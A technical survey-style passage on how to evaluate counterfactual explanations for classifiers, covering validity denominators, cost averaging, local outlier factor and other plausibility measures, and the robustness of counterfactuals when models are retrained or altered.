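ROAR-LIME looks for counterfactuals that survive the worst model change within a set range. On Wine Quality, its validity after change is 11 points higher than the nearest record's, but that figure counts only the candidates that worked on the base model. Kostrzewa and Zięba made 1,250 requests (250 for each of five base models), and about 910 of ROAR-LIME's candidates worked on the base model. About 847 of those survived an average change, compared with about 1,025 for the nearest record. As a share of all requests, ROAR-LIME is 14 points behind.

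APΔS failed at an earlier stage, by returning no candidate for some requests. On Breast Cancer, every candidate it returned was valid, but it reached its 30-second limit without returning one on 9.6% of requests. Counting those requests as failures lowers 58.5% to 53.1%. (Kostrzewa and Zięba multiply the rates for each base model and then average the products; multiplying the rounded averages gives 52.9%.) Coverage averaged 90.4% across the five base models, with a standard deviation of 19.8 points. Because coverage cannot exceed 100%, so large a spread is only possible if almost all the timeouts came from one base model, for which the method failed on nearly half of the requests. A faster computer or a longer limit might have prevented some of the timeouts, so coverage should be reported with the time limit.

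A candidate can also be missing because no permitted change would reach the target label. If a credit model relies on whether somebody has ever defaulted, for example, some applicants may have no way to be accepted. For linear models, Ustun and colleagues use an exact solver that either finds the lowest-cost permitted change or proves that none exists. With most other methods, an evaluator cannot tell whether the search failed or no such change exists. The comparison between methods is still fair because they are all tested on the same requests.

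Papers that report a single "validity" use different denominators. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi divide by the number of people for whom they tried to find a counterfactual, whereas *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) divides by the number of counterfactuals generated. For APΔS on the Breast Cancer dataset, the first definition gives 90.4% and the second gives 100%.

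### Averaging cost over the successes

Many papers average cost over valid counterfactuals only, since the distance to a point that doesn't reach the target label is of no use. This can favor methods that often fail, as in the AReS example. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi's comparison includes REVISE and CCHVAE, which both search a compressed representation of the data. On the Credit Default data, REVISE succeeded for only 22.1% of the 1,000 people and CCHVAE for 90.1%, yet REVISE appears better on average numerical cost, at 0.226 compared with 0.505.

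*Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this bias and adds that the obvious fix, comparing two methods only on the people both helped, can also fail. A method that only tries to change one feature will succeed only for people who need just one change, and it will look excellent on those people.

A better fix is to give every failure an infinite cost and report the median over all requests. CCHVAE then still has a finite median, but REVISE does not, because it failed for more than half of the people. Where two methods both succeed often, an evaluator can calculate how high the cost of the failures would have to be to reverse the result. On the same data, DiCE succeeded for everybody at an average cost of 0.111, and FlowCF succeeded for 84.1% at an average cost of 0.050. FlowCF would lose its advantage only if the remaining 15.9%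 needed changes with an average cost above 0.43, almost nine times the average for its successes. That is possible, since those people may be the hardest to help, but costs would have to vary greatly across the group.

The same caution applies to comparisons between models. When Ustun and colleagues strengthened a penalty that removes features from a credit model, the median cost rose from 0.20 to 0.39 while the test error barely changed. Those medians cover only people who could still be accepted, and the stronger penalty left some people with no way to be accepted, so the two medians understate the deterioration.

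### Rounding after the search

Many searches treat every feature as a continuous number and correct the values afterwards. Ustun and colleagues give the example of an explanation that reduces someone's credit cards from five to half a card. *DECE* (2020), a tool for exploring counterfactuals, uses "post-hoc validity" to mean validity after each value is rounded to the nearest one that makes sense. If rounding moves the prediction out of the target class, the tool keeps adjusting the most influential feature, in steps of a permitted size, until the prediction returns to that class or the tool reaches a limit.

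Rounding is riskier for categories than for numbers. A continuous search can return a person who is 0.6 "rents" and 0.4 "owns", and the model then counts 40% of the effect of owning a home. Rounding to the larger value, "rents", removes that effect entirely. *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) reports that such rounding lost the target class in experiments, and that the result could also be far from the lowest-cost solution. The unrounded cost is misleading too, because moving 0.4 of the way between two categories adds 0.8 to the l1 cost, while a real change adds 2. *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift* (2024) uses an asterisk in its results to mark the methods that mishandle categories. Rounding before freezing avoids both errors.

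### Methods that search on a stand-in model

Some methods search for a counterfactual on a simpler model, called a surrogate, instead of the base model. ROAR-LIME fits a linear model to the base model's outputs around the factual and optimises against it. Where the base model's boundary is curved, a point that the linear model places in the target class may not be in that class under the base model. ROAR-LIME's base validity was 99.7% on Breast Cancer but 72.8% on Wine Quality, even though Kostrzewa and Zięba had chosen the settings that gave the highest base validity on validation records. *Counterfactual Plans under Distributional Ambiguity* (2022) also attributes lower validity on the current model to an inaccurate linear surrogate.

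FlowCF trains against a surrogate neural network and does not query the real model when it produces an explanation. Its validity was at least 95% on four of the six datasets, but 88.8% on Bank Marketing and 84.1% on Credit Default. A lender that owns the model can check each candidate with a single query before sending it to the applicant. If the lender withholds an invalid candidate, the applicant has a missing explanation instead of an invalid one, which is better for the applicant but does not change end-to-end robustness.

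### Other thresholds and more than two classes

A cut-off of 0.5 is conventional, but lenders often require a higher one. In the loan example, A has a probability of 0.525, so it is no longer a counterfactual if the lender accepts only above 0.6. The lowest l1 cost for this applicant rises from 0.10 at a cut-off of 0.5 to 0.14 at 0.6 and 0.24 at 0.8. On HELOC, Dutta and colleagues found that the average l1 cost of FOCUS rose from 0.21 at 0.5 to 0.59 at 0.7 and 2.11 at 0.8. At still higher cut-offs, the search sometimes found no counterfactual, because tree ensembles rarely give such high scores. An evaluator should therefore use the cut-off that will apply in practice, both in the search and in the count.

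Researchers even differ on how to treat exact ties. Dutta and colleagues accept only scores above 0.5, while Hamman and colleagues accept scores of 0.5 or more. A loan applicant whom the model scores at exactly 0.5 is therefore refused under the first rule and approved under the second.

With three or more classes, a counterfactual can change the label without reaching the target. Suppose a lender can refuse, refer to a human or approve. A counterfactual that moves somebody from "refuse" to "refer" doesn't get them the loan. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* counts a counterfactual as valid only if the target class has the highest probability of all the classes. That probability can be below 0.5. With 0.40 for "approve", 0.35 for "refer" and 0.25 for "refuse", the model approves, but a program that tests for 0.5 would wrongly record a failure. Furman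 and colleagues reduce their multiclass datasets to one pair of classes, which removes the ambiguity but also makes the task easier.

### How precise a validity figure is

If p is the observed share of successes among n independent cases, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For one base model with 250 candidates and a base validity of 72.8%, this gives √(0.728 × 0.272/250), or 2.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 72.8%, from 67.3% to 78.3%. An alternative with 75% validity on a similar sample would not be clearly better.

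This interval accounts only for variation from sampling applicants. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's results, ROAR-LIME's base validity had a standard deviation of 4.9 points across the five base models. Sampling applicants would alone produce a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so the models probably also differ in how well a linear surrogate fits them. Treating the base models as the independent runs gives an interval of ±6.1 points, compared with ±2.5 from pooling all 1,250 candidates.

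The formula fails at 100%, where it gives a standard error of zero. Many methods reach a base validity of 100%, often on small samples such as the 60 or so rejected records per base model in Breast Cancer. If the true rate were 95%, all 60 counterfactuals would succeed about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046). Observing 60 successes out of 60 therefore rules out a failure rate much above 5%, but not one of 2% or 3%.

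## Measuring how well a counterfactual fits the data

An evaluator compares each counterfactual with real records to find unrealistic ones, like point C in the loan example, which cost and base validity cannot identify. Researchers usually call a counterfactual's fit to the data its plausibility. *Don't Explain Noise* (Forel, Parmentier and Vidal, 2022) defines a plausible counterfactual as one that is not an outlier of the target class. In the paper's experiments, plausibility did not help counterfactuals survive retraining, so an evaluator has to measure plausibility and robustness to retraining separately.

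### Building the local outlier factor

The simplest check is the counterfactual's distance to the nearest real record, but a distance that is normal in one part of the data can be unusual in another. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues showed this in *LOF* (2000) with a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100 and a single point just outside the tight one. The single point is closer to the tight cluster than the points of the loose cluster are to each other, so any distance threshold that marks it as an outlier also marks the points of the loose cluster.

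LOF avoids this problem by comparing densities instead of distances. The calculation for a point p and a set of reference records has five steps.

1. Find the k reference records nearest to p.
2. For each of these neighbours o, find its k-distance, the distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbour.
3. Compute the reachability distance from p to o, which is max(k-distance of o, distance between p and o).
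4. Average the reachability distances over the k neighbours. The local density of p is 1 divided by this average.
5. Divide each neighbour's density by the density of p. The average of these ratios is the LOF.

The maximum in step 3 treats every point within a neighbour's k-distance as equally near to that neighbour, so the density doesn't jump when p lies very close to a record.

Suppose five records have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a single feature, and k = 2. The nearest neighbours of record 5 are records 4 and 3, at reachability distances of 1 and 2. The average distance is 1.5, so the density at record 5 is 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

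| Record | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-distance | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Local density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A counterfactual at 3.4 has neighbours 3 and 4. They are 0.4 and 0.6 away, but both have a k-distance of 1, so both reachability distances are 1. Its density is therefore 1. The neighbours' densities are 1 and 0.67, so the LOF is (1 + 0.67)/2, or 0.83. A counterfactual at 8 has neighbours 5 and 4, at distances of 3 and 4. Its density is 1/3.5, or 0.286. Its neighbours' densities are both 0.67, so the LOF is 0.67/0.286, or 2.33.

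The ratio is near 1 for points deep inside a cluster. Breunig and colleagues prove that for these points it lies between 1/r and r, where r is the largest reachability distance in the cluster divided by the smallest. There is no similar rule for how high the ratio must be for a point to count as unrealistic.

### Ratios, signs and labels

Most evaluators calculate the ratio with a software library, which changes its scale. According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *LocalOutlierFactor*, `score_samples` returns the ratio with a minus sign, so higher scores are more normal. `decision_function` subtracts an offset of −1.5 from that score, so outliers fall below zero, and `predict` returns only a label. These methods would return the following for the two counterfactuals above.

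| Counterfactual | LOF ratio | `score_samples` | `decision_function` | `predict` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 0.83 | −0.83 | 0.67 | +1 |
| 8 | 2.33 | −2.33 | −0.83 | −1 |

A published "LOF" of −0.83 could therefore be the score of a very ordinary point or of a clear outlier. The same confusion appears in descriptions of methods. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) presents a search that discards outliers and describes candidates with LOF scores above a threshold as inliers, which is correct for the library's negated score but not for the ratio.

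Both Dutta and colleagues and Hamman and colleagues report the average label, m, from which the share of inliers is (m + 1)/2. On HELOC, Dutta and colleagues report 0.40 for Feature Tweaking, so 70% of its counterfactuals were inliers. For FOCUS with the cut-off raised to 0.8 and l1 as the cost, they report −0.70, so 15% were inliers.

The label doesn't show how far out a point is. In the example with five records, the ratio passes 1.5 at 6.5, so counterfactuals at 6.4 and 6.6 get different labels, while those at 8 and 100 get the same one. The average ratio does reflect how far out points are, but one extreme point can dominate it. In an example from the scikit-learn documentation, four records have ratios of 0.98, 1.04, 73.37 and 0.98, which gives a mean of 19.1 and a median of 1.01.

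### When the counterfactual is a real record

By default, the library scores only the records it was fitted on. Calling `fit_predict` on a batch of counterfactuals therefore compares them with one another, and a batch clustered in one unrealistic region can look dense. To compare counterfactuals with real data, the evaluator has to fit the model on the reference records in novelty mode and then score the counterfactuals as new points.

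Novelty mode causes a problem for methods that return real records, such as the nearest-record baseline. According to the documentation, it should not be used on records from the reference set, because each of them then counts as its own neighbour. In the example, record 5 has a ratio of 1.25 when scored normally and 1.00 when scored as a new point.

The error lowers the ratio most for isolated records. Suppose the reference set also contains a record at 8. Its ratio is normally 2.33, but when it is scored as a new point, its neighbours are itself and record 5, and the ratio drops to 1.67. With k = 2, half of the average comes from comparing the record with itself. With scikit-learn's default of 20 neighbours, the self-comparison has a weight of one twentieth, so it mainly affects records close to the cut-off. The remedy in the scikit-learn user guide is to read the scores of reference records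 from `negative_outlier_factor_`. Removing the record from the reference set before scoring it also works.

### Five choices that change the result

Breunig and colleagues recommend using at least 10 neighbours (k), because with fewer, even perfectly uniform data can produce ratios well above 1. For most of their datasets, 10 to 20 worked well. But the ratio does not rise or fall steadily with k. In a test with groups of 10, 35 and 500 points, the points in the group of 10 were strong outliers for k from 10 to 35, then behaved much like those in the group of 35, and both groups began to stand out as outliers at about 45. A small group of unusual applicants can thus be classed as normal or abnormal depending on k. Breunig and colleagues suggest computing the ratio over a range of k and keeping the maximum.

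**Distance and scaling.** The library uses straight-line distance by default, so scaling determines how much each feature matters. Suppose incomes run from £0 to £200,000 with a standard deviation of £20,000, and half of all applicants own a home. If both features are scaled to run from 0 to 1, a £40,000 difference in income counts as 0.2 and a difference in home ownership counts as 1. If each feature is instead divided by its standard deviation, both differences count as 2. One-hot encoding gives categorical features still more weight, as it does in the cost.

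Dutta and colleagues ran FOCUS on HELOC at three cut-offs common to both scalings, minimising l2 cost. The table gives their average labels, with the share of inliers in brackets.

| Cut-off in the search | Features between 0 and 1 | Standardised features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 (81.5%) | 0.69 (84.5%) |
| 0.7 | 0.30 (65%) | 0.59 (79.5%) |
| 0.8 | −0.20 (40%) | 0.55 (77.5%) |

One of the researchers' objections to raising the cut-off is that it makes counterfactuals unrealistic. The figures strongly support this when features are scaled between 0 and 1, because the share of inliers falls by half. With standardised features, it falls by only 7 percentage points. The scaling may have affected the search as well as the score, since the closest counterfactual on one scale is not always the closest on the other. Part of the gap therefore probably comes from scoring different counterfactuals.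 An evaluator can separate the two effects by scoring the same counterfactuals under both scalings.

Standardising can raise or lower the score. On German Credit, it lowered the average label for "conservative counterfactuals" (real records that pass a stability test) from 0.94 to 0.69.

A counterfactual's LOF depends on which records are in the reference set. Suppose a model rejected the records at 1 to 5 and accepted those at 9 to 13, with its boundary at 5.5. A counterfactual at 5.6 has an LOF of 1.20 if the reference set contains all ten records and 2.60 if it contains only the accepted ones. The lower value is a fair indication of whether such a person could exist. The other is higher because no accepted person closely resembles the counterfactual.

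When an evaluator measures fit against all the data, a counterfactual can score well by barely changing the rejected applicant's record, because it stays close to that record's neighbours. To check whether the advice brings the applicant close to accepted people, the evaluator should therefore measure fit against the target class only. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* narrows the reference set further, to records of that class that the model also classifies correctly.

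The default cut-off of 1.5 is a convention. The library's documentation says it follows the original paper, but Breunig and colleagues use 1.5 there only to decide which German footballers to list as outliers. An evaluator can instead set the library's `contamination` parameter to a value such as 0.05, so that 5% of the reference records count as outliers. Failing the test then has a clear meaning, which is that the counterfactual is more isolated than about 95% of the reference records.

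**Duplicates.** If more than k records are identical, the distances between them are all zero and their density is infinite. With k = 2, a counterfactual at 1.1 next to three identical records at 1 has an infinite ratio, even though it is almost identical to three real people. Breunig and colleagues assume that there are no duplicates, and suggest counting only neighbours at distinct positions if there are. Coarse or rounded tabular data can easily contain enough duplicates to cause this problem.

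### Real records with a poor score

Some real records count as outliers. On HELOC with l2 cost, Dutta and colleagues' nearest-record baseline has an average label of 0.69 with features between 0 and 1, and 0.87 with standardised features, so about 15% and 6% of these real records were outliers. With features between 0 and 1, 81.5% of the counterfactuals from FOCUS at a cut-off of 0.5 are inliers, only 3 points below the real records.

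Hamman and colleagues report a stranger result on CTG, a dataset of 2,126 fetal heart rate recordings, where the counterfactuals change a suspect or pathological recording into a healthy one. The nearest-record baseline had an average label of 1.00, so every counterfactual was an inlier. T-Rex:NN, which returns the nearest record that also passes a robustness test, averaged −0.33. Two thirds of its counterfactuals were outliers, although all of them were real recordings. ROAR, which generates new points, averaged 0.64.

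Hamman and colleagues do not explain the score of −0.33, and write that these counterfactuals are "guaranteed to be realistic since they are data supported". At least two explanations are possible, though both are inferences. The robustness test selects places where the model's output is high and changes little, and these may be at the edge of the data. The distances are consistent with this, since T-Rex:NN moved people 5.7 times as far as the baseline did (2.22 compared with 0.39 in l1). The test may also have left so few eligible records that many people were given the same ones. Three records, two of them outliers, would be enough to produce −0.33 if each were used equally often. Counting the distinct records returned would show whether this happened. Scoring the records in novelty mode is an unlikely explanation, because that error makes isolated records look more normal.

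A case that LOF marks as an outlier is rare but may still be possible. Among Breunig and colleagues' 375 footballers, the strongest outlier, with a ratio of 1.87, was Michael Preetz, the league's top scorer that season. Another was a goalkeeper who had scored seven goals because he took his team's penalties. Both records were real, but few other players could have matched them. When advice to a loan applicant is based on a real record, a poor LOF score for that record is a reason to examine it but does not prove that the advice is unrealistic.

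The opposite error is also possible. Dutta and colleagues' RobX moves a counterfactual towards a stable real record. Applied to Feature Tweaking on HELOC with l1 cost, it reached an average label of 0.92, compared with 0.81 for the nearest real records. The invented points scored higher because they lie in denser parts of the data, which makes them more typical than the real applicants but cannot make them more real.

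### What other measures detect and miss

Several other measures are in use, and each has its own blind spot.

| Measure | Detects | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| LOF | Points in sparser surroundings than their neighbours | Odd groups with more than k members |
| Distance to the nearest accepted record | Points far from every accepted case | That the nearest case is itself an oddity |
| Isolation forest | Values near the extremes of the data | How far a value lies beyond the data |
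| Kernel density | Thinly populated regions, with few features | Much of the structure when there are many features |
| Normalizing-flow likelihood | Thinly populated regions, also with many features | Whatever the flow has learned wrongly |
| Agreement of a second classifier | Points that depend on one model's quirks | Unrealistic people whom any model would accept |
| Connection to real examples | Pockets of the target class without data | Remote points in the same region as real data |

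**The distance to the nearest record** is the easiest measure to interpret, because it is in the same units as the cost. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* turns it into a ratio by dividing the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest record of the target class by the distance from that record to its own nearest neighbour in the class. On a two-feature version of the iris flower data, one counterfactual from Growing Spheres had a ratio of 0.82 and one from a method called HCLS had a ratio of 12.98. For HCLS, 86.7% of the ratios were below 3, but some of the rest were around 14.

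The paper equates this ratio with LOF at k = 1, which is not quite right. LOF has a minimum reachability distance, so at k = 1 it can never fall below 1 and could not be 0.82. In the example with five records, the counterfactual at 3.4 has a relative distance of 0.4 but an LOF of 1 at k = 1.

An **isolation forest** grows many trees that cut the data at random values of randomly chosen features, and counts the cuts needed to separate a point from the rest. Outliers need fewer cuts. But all the cuts lie within the range of the reference records. In the example with five records, counterfactuals at 8 and 800 both follow the same path through every tree as record 5. The method also cuts one feature at a time, so it can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values.

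A **kernel density** estimate places a small bell curve on each record and adds the curves up. The width of the curves has little effect on the estimate in the middle of the data but a large effect outside it. With a width of 1, the density is 0.20 at 3.4 and 0.0009 at 8. Reducing the width to 0.5 leaves the density at 3.4 unchanged at 0.20 but makes the density at 8 about 375,000 times lower. With many features, almost every point is far from most of the records, so the estimate becomes unreliable.

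A **normalizing flow** is a neural network that turns a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, into the distribution of the data through reversible steps. To find the density of a point x, the program runs the network backwards to the matching point z, takes the density of z and divides it by how much the network stretches space there. For example, if x = 2z + 3, the point x = 5 comes from z = 1. The standard bell curve has a density of 0.242 at z = 1, and the network stretches distances by a factor of 2, so the density of x is 0.121.

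PPCEF, presented by Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024) in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, trains a normalizing flow to model the density of each class. It then searches for a close counterfactual whose density under the target class is at least the median density of the training data. This threshold is demanding. About half of all real records fall below it, so real records would score about 50%. The researchers tested PPCEF on seven datasets with only numerical features, so their results do not show how well a flow handles categorical ones.

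Log densities also depend on the units of the features. The paper's version of HELOC has 23 features, and scaling each to run from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 would lower every log density by about 106 without changing anything about the applicants. An evaluator can therefore compare log densities between methods on one dataset, but not between datasets.

**A second classifier.** The evaluator trains a different kind of model on the same data and counts how many counterfactuals it also puts in the target class. In the loan example, the tilted model rejects point C, which shows that C's validity depends on the base model. Agreement is weaker evidence of realism. Dutta and colleagues give the example of an applicant who is exceptionally good at everything, whom most models would accept even though the data may contain no such person. This check also overlaps with validity after change, so the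 two results are not independent evidence.

**Connection to real examples.** A classifier can create small pockets of the target class that contain no training records. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* calls a counterfactual connected if a chain of small steps leads from it to a real record of the target class without leaving that class. In a deliberately overfitted model of the iris data, 17.8% of the counterfactuals were not connected. Measuring only the distance to real records can miss this problem, because a pocket may be close to those records but separated from them by a strip of another class.

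In the loan example, point C passes this test. The base model accepts everything above a straight line, so a direct path leads from C to the accepted applicant at B. The test detects artefacts of the model, so it misses C's problem, which is a lack of nearby data. The result also depends on the step length, which must be short enough not to jump over a strip of the other class. With many features, checking such chains may require very many generated points.

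### The same counterfactuals under several measures

Wielopolski and colleagues showed how much the choice of measure matters by scoring the same counterfactuals with LOF, an isolation forest and a flow. Their isolation forest score is above 0 for normal points and below 0 for outliers. The table gives some of their results for a logistic regression model. CBCE builds counterfactuals by combining features of similar real cases, and CEGP guides its search towards typical examples of the target class.

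| Dataset and method | Average LOF | Isolation score | Above the density threshold | Average log density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, CBCE | 1.06 | 0.05 | 37% | 2.13 |
| Wine, CEGP | 1.08 | 0.05 | 1% | −0.15 |
| Blobs, CBCE | 1.02 | 0.03 | 27% | −35.52 |
| Blobs, CEGP | 2.43 | −0.07 | 0% | −9.08 |
| HELOC, Wachter | 265 million | 0.03 | 0% | −15.09 |
| HELOC, PPCEF | 64.7 million | 0.07 | 100% | 32.42 |

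On Wine, CBCE and CEGP have almost the same LOF and isolation score, but 37% of CBCE's counterfactuals pass the density threshold, compared with only 1% of CEGP's. On Blobs, CBCE is clearly better than CEGP on three measures but clearly worse on average log density. More than a quarter of its counterfactuals pass the threshold, so a minority with extremely low density probably pulls the average down. These counterfactuals do not show up in the average LOF or the isolation score. The measures may disagree partly because the flow models the density of the target class alone, while LOF and the isolation forest may have used all the data.

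The LOF values for HELOC are useless as they stand. All of PPCEF's counterfactuals pass the density threshold and their isolation score is normal, but their average LOF is 64.7 million. Duplicate records are the likely cause, though Wielopolski and colleagues do not explain the figure. CBCE, which reuses values from real records, had an average LOF of 1.10 on the same data.

The figures for other base models suggest that a few points dominate the average. PPCEF's average LOF on HELOC was 142 million when the base model was a neural network and 1.08 when it was an ensemble of neural decision trees. The average log density was almost the same, at 32.07 and 31.85. The median LOF would probably have been near 1 throughout.

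PPCEF looks for points above the density threshold, so its 100% only confirms that the search worked, like RNCE's perfect score on its own kind of certificate. The isolation score is better evidence because the search did not use it. Similarly, a good LOF score would only confirm that the search in Guerrero and Rojas's method worked, because the method uses LOF as a hard constraint. An evaluator should always include a measure that none of the methods optimises.

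### What to report

A useful LOF result includes the settings, the distribution and a comparison with real people. For example, a report might say, "We computed LOF with k = 20, straight-line distance and standardised features, using accepted training records as the reference set. With a cut-off of 1.5, 78% of 250 base-valid counterfactuals are inliers, compared with 93% of accepted test records. The median ratio is 1.2 and the 90th percentile is 2.1." The comparison matters most, because without it a reader cannot tell whether 78% is good. The accepted test records should not be in the reference set, so that the library can score them the same way as the counterfactuals.

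The share of inliers needs a margin of error, as validity does. For n independent counterfactuals with an average label m, the standard error of the average is √((1 − m²)/n). With m = 0.40 and n = 250, the standard error is 0.058 and the 95% interval runs from 0.29 to 0.51.

The most useful measure to add to LOF is the distance to the nearest accepted record, reported as a median and a 90th percentile in the same units as the cost. It needs no density model, and duplicates do not distort it. For numerical data with many features, a flow likelihood adds information that the distance does not capture, provided the evaluator first checks that the flow assigns sensible densities to test records. The connection test is worth running mainly when the base model may have overfitted.

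Before ranking methods on realism, the evaluator should repeat the LOF calculation on the frozen counterfactuals with a second scaling and a second value of k. If the order of two methods changes, the data do not support ranking one as more realistic. Reading the ten counterfactuals with the highest ratios also helps, because ten are enough to reveal a negative income, a block of duplicates or a real but exceptional customer. Each of these needs a different correction.

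## Testing counterfactuals on retrained and altered models

Validity after change is a probability, so it only has a value for a stated set of changed models. Kostrzewa and Zięba write it as

R(x′) = Pr[f(x′) is the target class], with f drawn from Q

where x′ is the counterfactual and Q is the change family. The evaluator trains several models from that family, keeps the counterfactual fixed and counts how many accept it. The average over all base-valid counterfactuals is the figure for a method.

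Papers use different names for this quantity. Jiang and colleagues call it "validity after retraining" and note that other researchers use "recourse reliability". *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* instead reports the share of counterfactuals that fail, which it calls the "invalidation rate". Other papers use that term for the rate of failure when a person carries out the advice inexactly.

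Suppose the lender in the loan example retrains and is equally likely to get any of four models. Each accepts an applicant when its z is above 0.

| Changed model | z at A | z at B | z at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11u + 9v − 8.2 | −0.09 | 1.35 | 3.65 |
| 9u + 11v − 7.9 | 0.19 | 1.55 | 5.25 |
| 12u + 6v − 7.5 | −0.18 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| 14u + 2v − 6.9 | −0.36 | 1.00 | −0.80 |
| Validity after change | 25% | 100% | 75% |

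Point C has the highest base probability of the three (0.989, compared with 0.818 for B), yet the last model classifies it as a refusal, as the tilted model did earlier. The data include no past applicants near C, so they don't determine how much weight savings should get there. Hamman and colleagues show the same effect by retraining a neural network from different starting weights on an artificial dataset with two features. The decision boundary moved a lot where there were few data points and very little where there were many.

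All four changed models still refuse the original applicant, with z between −0.8 and −1.9. An evaluator should check this, because a changed model that accepts everybody would give any set of counterfactuals 100% validity. Reporting the share of factuals that the changed models still refuse lets readers check whether this explains a high validity score.

### How the test developed

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, were the first to try to measure whether counterfactuals stay valid after a lender or court retrains its model on shifted data. They trained a model on one dataset, generated counterfactuals, trained a second model with the same settings on a second dataset, and counted how many counterfactuals the second model rejected. They used three pairs of datasets: bail decisions from 1978 and 1980, school records from Jordan and Kuwait, and German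 Credit before and after coding errors were corrected.

The share of counterfactuals that failed ranged from 0% to 100%. On the bail data, a logistic regression had an accuracy of 94% before the update and 95.4% after it, but 98% of the Wachter counterfactuals failed. With gradient-boosted trees on the same data, fewer than 1% failed. Good accuracy before and after an update is therefore weak evidence that counterfactuals will remain valid.

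These extremes probably arise because each figure comes from a single changed model. If the whole boundary moves towards the target class, most of the counterfactuals just past it fail, and if it moves the other way, they all remain valid. Rawal and colleagues derive a formula for the first case. Suppose the boundary of a linear model moves by δ without tilting, and the counterfactuals' distances beyond the old boundary follow an exponential distribution with rate ρ. Then a share 1 − e^(−ρδ) fails. If the counterfactuals are on average 0.02 past the old boundary (ρ = 50) and the boundary moves by the same distance, 63% fail.

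Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, tested on the same three kinds of shift and presented ROAR, which they describe as the first method designed to handle them. ROAR alternates between finding the change to the model's weights, within a set range, that is worst for the current candidate counterfactual and adjusting the candidate to withstand that change. The researchers report robustness of 67% to 100%.

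Black, Wang and colleagues, in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, tested counterfactuals on many models with seemingly trivial changes, rather than on single models after large shifts. For each dataset they trained 100 networks that differed from the base model only in the random seed, and another 100 that each left out one training record. On Taiwanese credit data, 78% of the counterfactuals with the lowest l1 cost failed when the seed changed, and 30% failed when one record was removed. The highest failure rate was 94%, on a dataset of epileptic seizures.

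Their results also show the limits of a proof by Rawal and colleagues that, under simplifying assumptions, counterfactuals with a higher cost are less likely to fail. This holds for a linear model, where moving further past the boundary always takes a person further from it. A neural network can have several boundaries, and moving away from one can bring a person closer to another. Across the six datasets, differences in cost explained at most 17% of the variation in how often counterfactuals failed. On HELOC, a method with an average l2 cost of 0.45 failed 34% of the time under new seeds, while another with a cost of 0.32 failed 11% of the time. The counterfactuals that failed least still tended to have a cost above the minimum, so some extra distance seems necessary but does not guarantee that a counterfactual will remain valid.

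Forel and colleagues kept the data fixed and retrained random forests, which vary between runs because each tree learns from a different random sample. The closest counterfactuals remained valid between 17% and 92% of the time, and on five of the eight datasets fewer than half did. Because they used an exact solver, the failures cannot be due to a search that stopped early.

A closest counterfactual for a forest typically gets barely half of the trees' votes. If each tree in a new forest also has a 50% chance of voting for the target class at that point, the new forest will accept the counterfactual about half the time, however many trees it has. Several results are well below 50%, probably because the search finds points where the original forest gave the target class unusually many votes. If each tree's true chance is 45%, a forest of 100 trees reaches half of the votes only about 18% of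 the time, close to the 17% measured on the Spambase dataset.

The proposed remedy is to require more votes from the original forest. For 90% survival with 100 trees, the formula sets the threshold at about 57 votes instead of 50. This worked on every dataset except Spambase, which needed an extra safety margin. Adding new records before retraining gave very similar results, which suggests that the randomness of training caused most of the failures.

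### Eight ways to change the same model

By 2026, researchers had tested robust methods on many kinds of model change, but they usually tested each method on the kind it was designed for. Kostrzewa and Zięba tested six robust methods and two baselines on the same changed models. They used four datasets and five base networks per dataset. Each base network has 25 changed models in each of eight change families, for a total of 1,000 changed models per dataset.

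They also measured how much each family changes the model by counting the test records that receive a different decision. Unlike comparing weights, this works even when the new network has a different shape.

| Change family | How the changed models are made | Decisions that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Resample the training records | 4.92% |
| Architecture | Change the network's width and depth | 4.69% |
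| New initialisation | Change the random seed | 4.57% |
| Label update | Flip 1%, 5% or 10% of the training labels | 3.69% |
| Training configuration | Change the optimiser, learning rate or weight decay | 3.10% |
| Data addition | Add 25% to 100% of the update pool | 2.18% |
| Data deletion | Delete 1%, 5% or 10% of the training records | 1.87% |
| Bounded parameter change | Shift the weights at random within a small range | 0.95% |

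A change to the model that alters the decisions for few ordinary applicants can still invalidate many counterfactuals. Retraining with a new seed changes fewer than one decision in 20 on average, yet on Breast Cancer it invalidated half of the Wachter counterfactuals. The closest counterfactuals lie near the decision boundary, where models tend to disagree.

Two of the methods, APΔS and RNCE, certify counterfactuals against bounded parameter changes, the family of model changes that alters the fewest decisions. On Breast Cancer, 94% of APΔS's counterfactuals survived such changes, but only 16% survived a new architecture and 11% a new seed. The average over all eight families is 58.5%, far from all three of these rates.

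### What survived, and at what distance

The next table gives validity after change, averaged over the eight families. The number in brackets is the distance, measured as the average change per feature in median absolute deviations.

| Method | Breast Cancer | Diabetes | Wine Quality | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 67.8% (1.16) | 58.6% (0.45) | 60.2% (0.31) | 52.1% (0.44) |
| Nearest record | 94.8% (1.55) | 85.9% (1.20) | 82.0% (0.72) | 83.1% (0.86) |
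| APΔS | 58.5% (0.69) | 83.5% (0.28) | 95.7% (0.24) | 94.7% (0.36) |
| RBR | 77.1% (1.10) | 81.7% (0.54) | 76.5% (0.33) | 66.8% (0.49) |
| ROAR-LIME | 94.9% (1.23) | 93.2% (1.31) | 93.1% (0.41) | 92.7% (0.48) |
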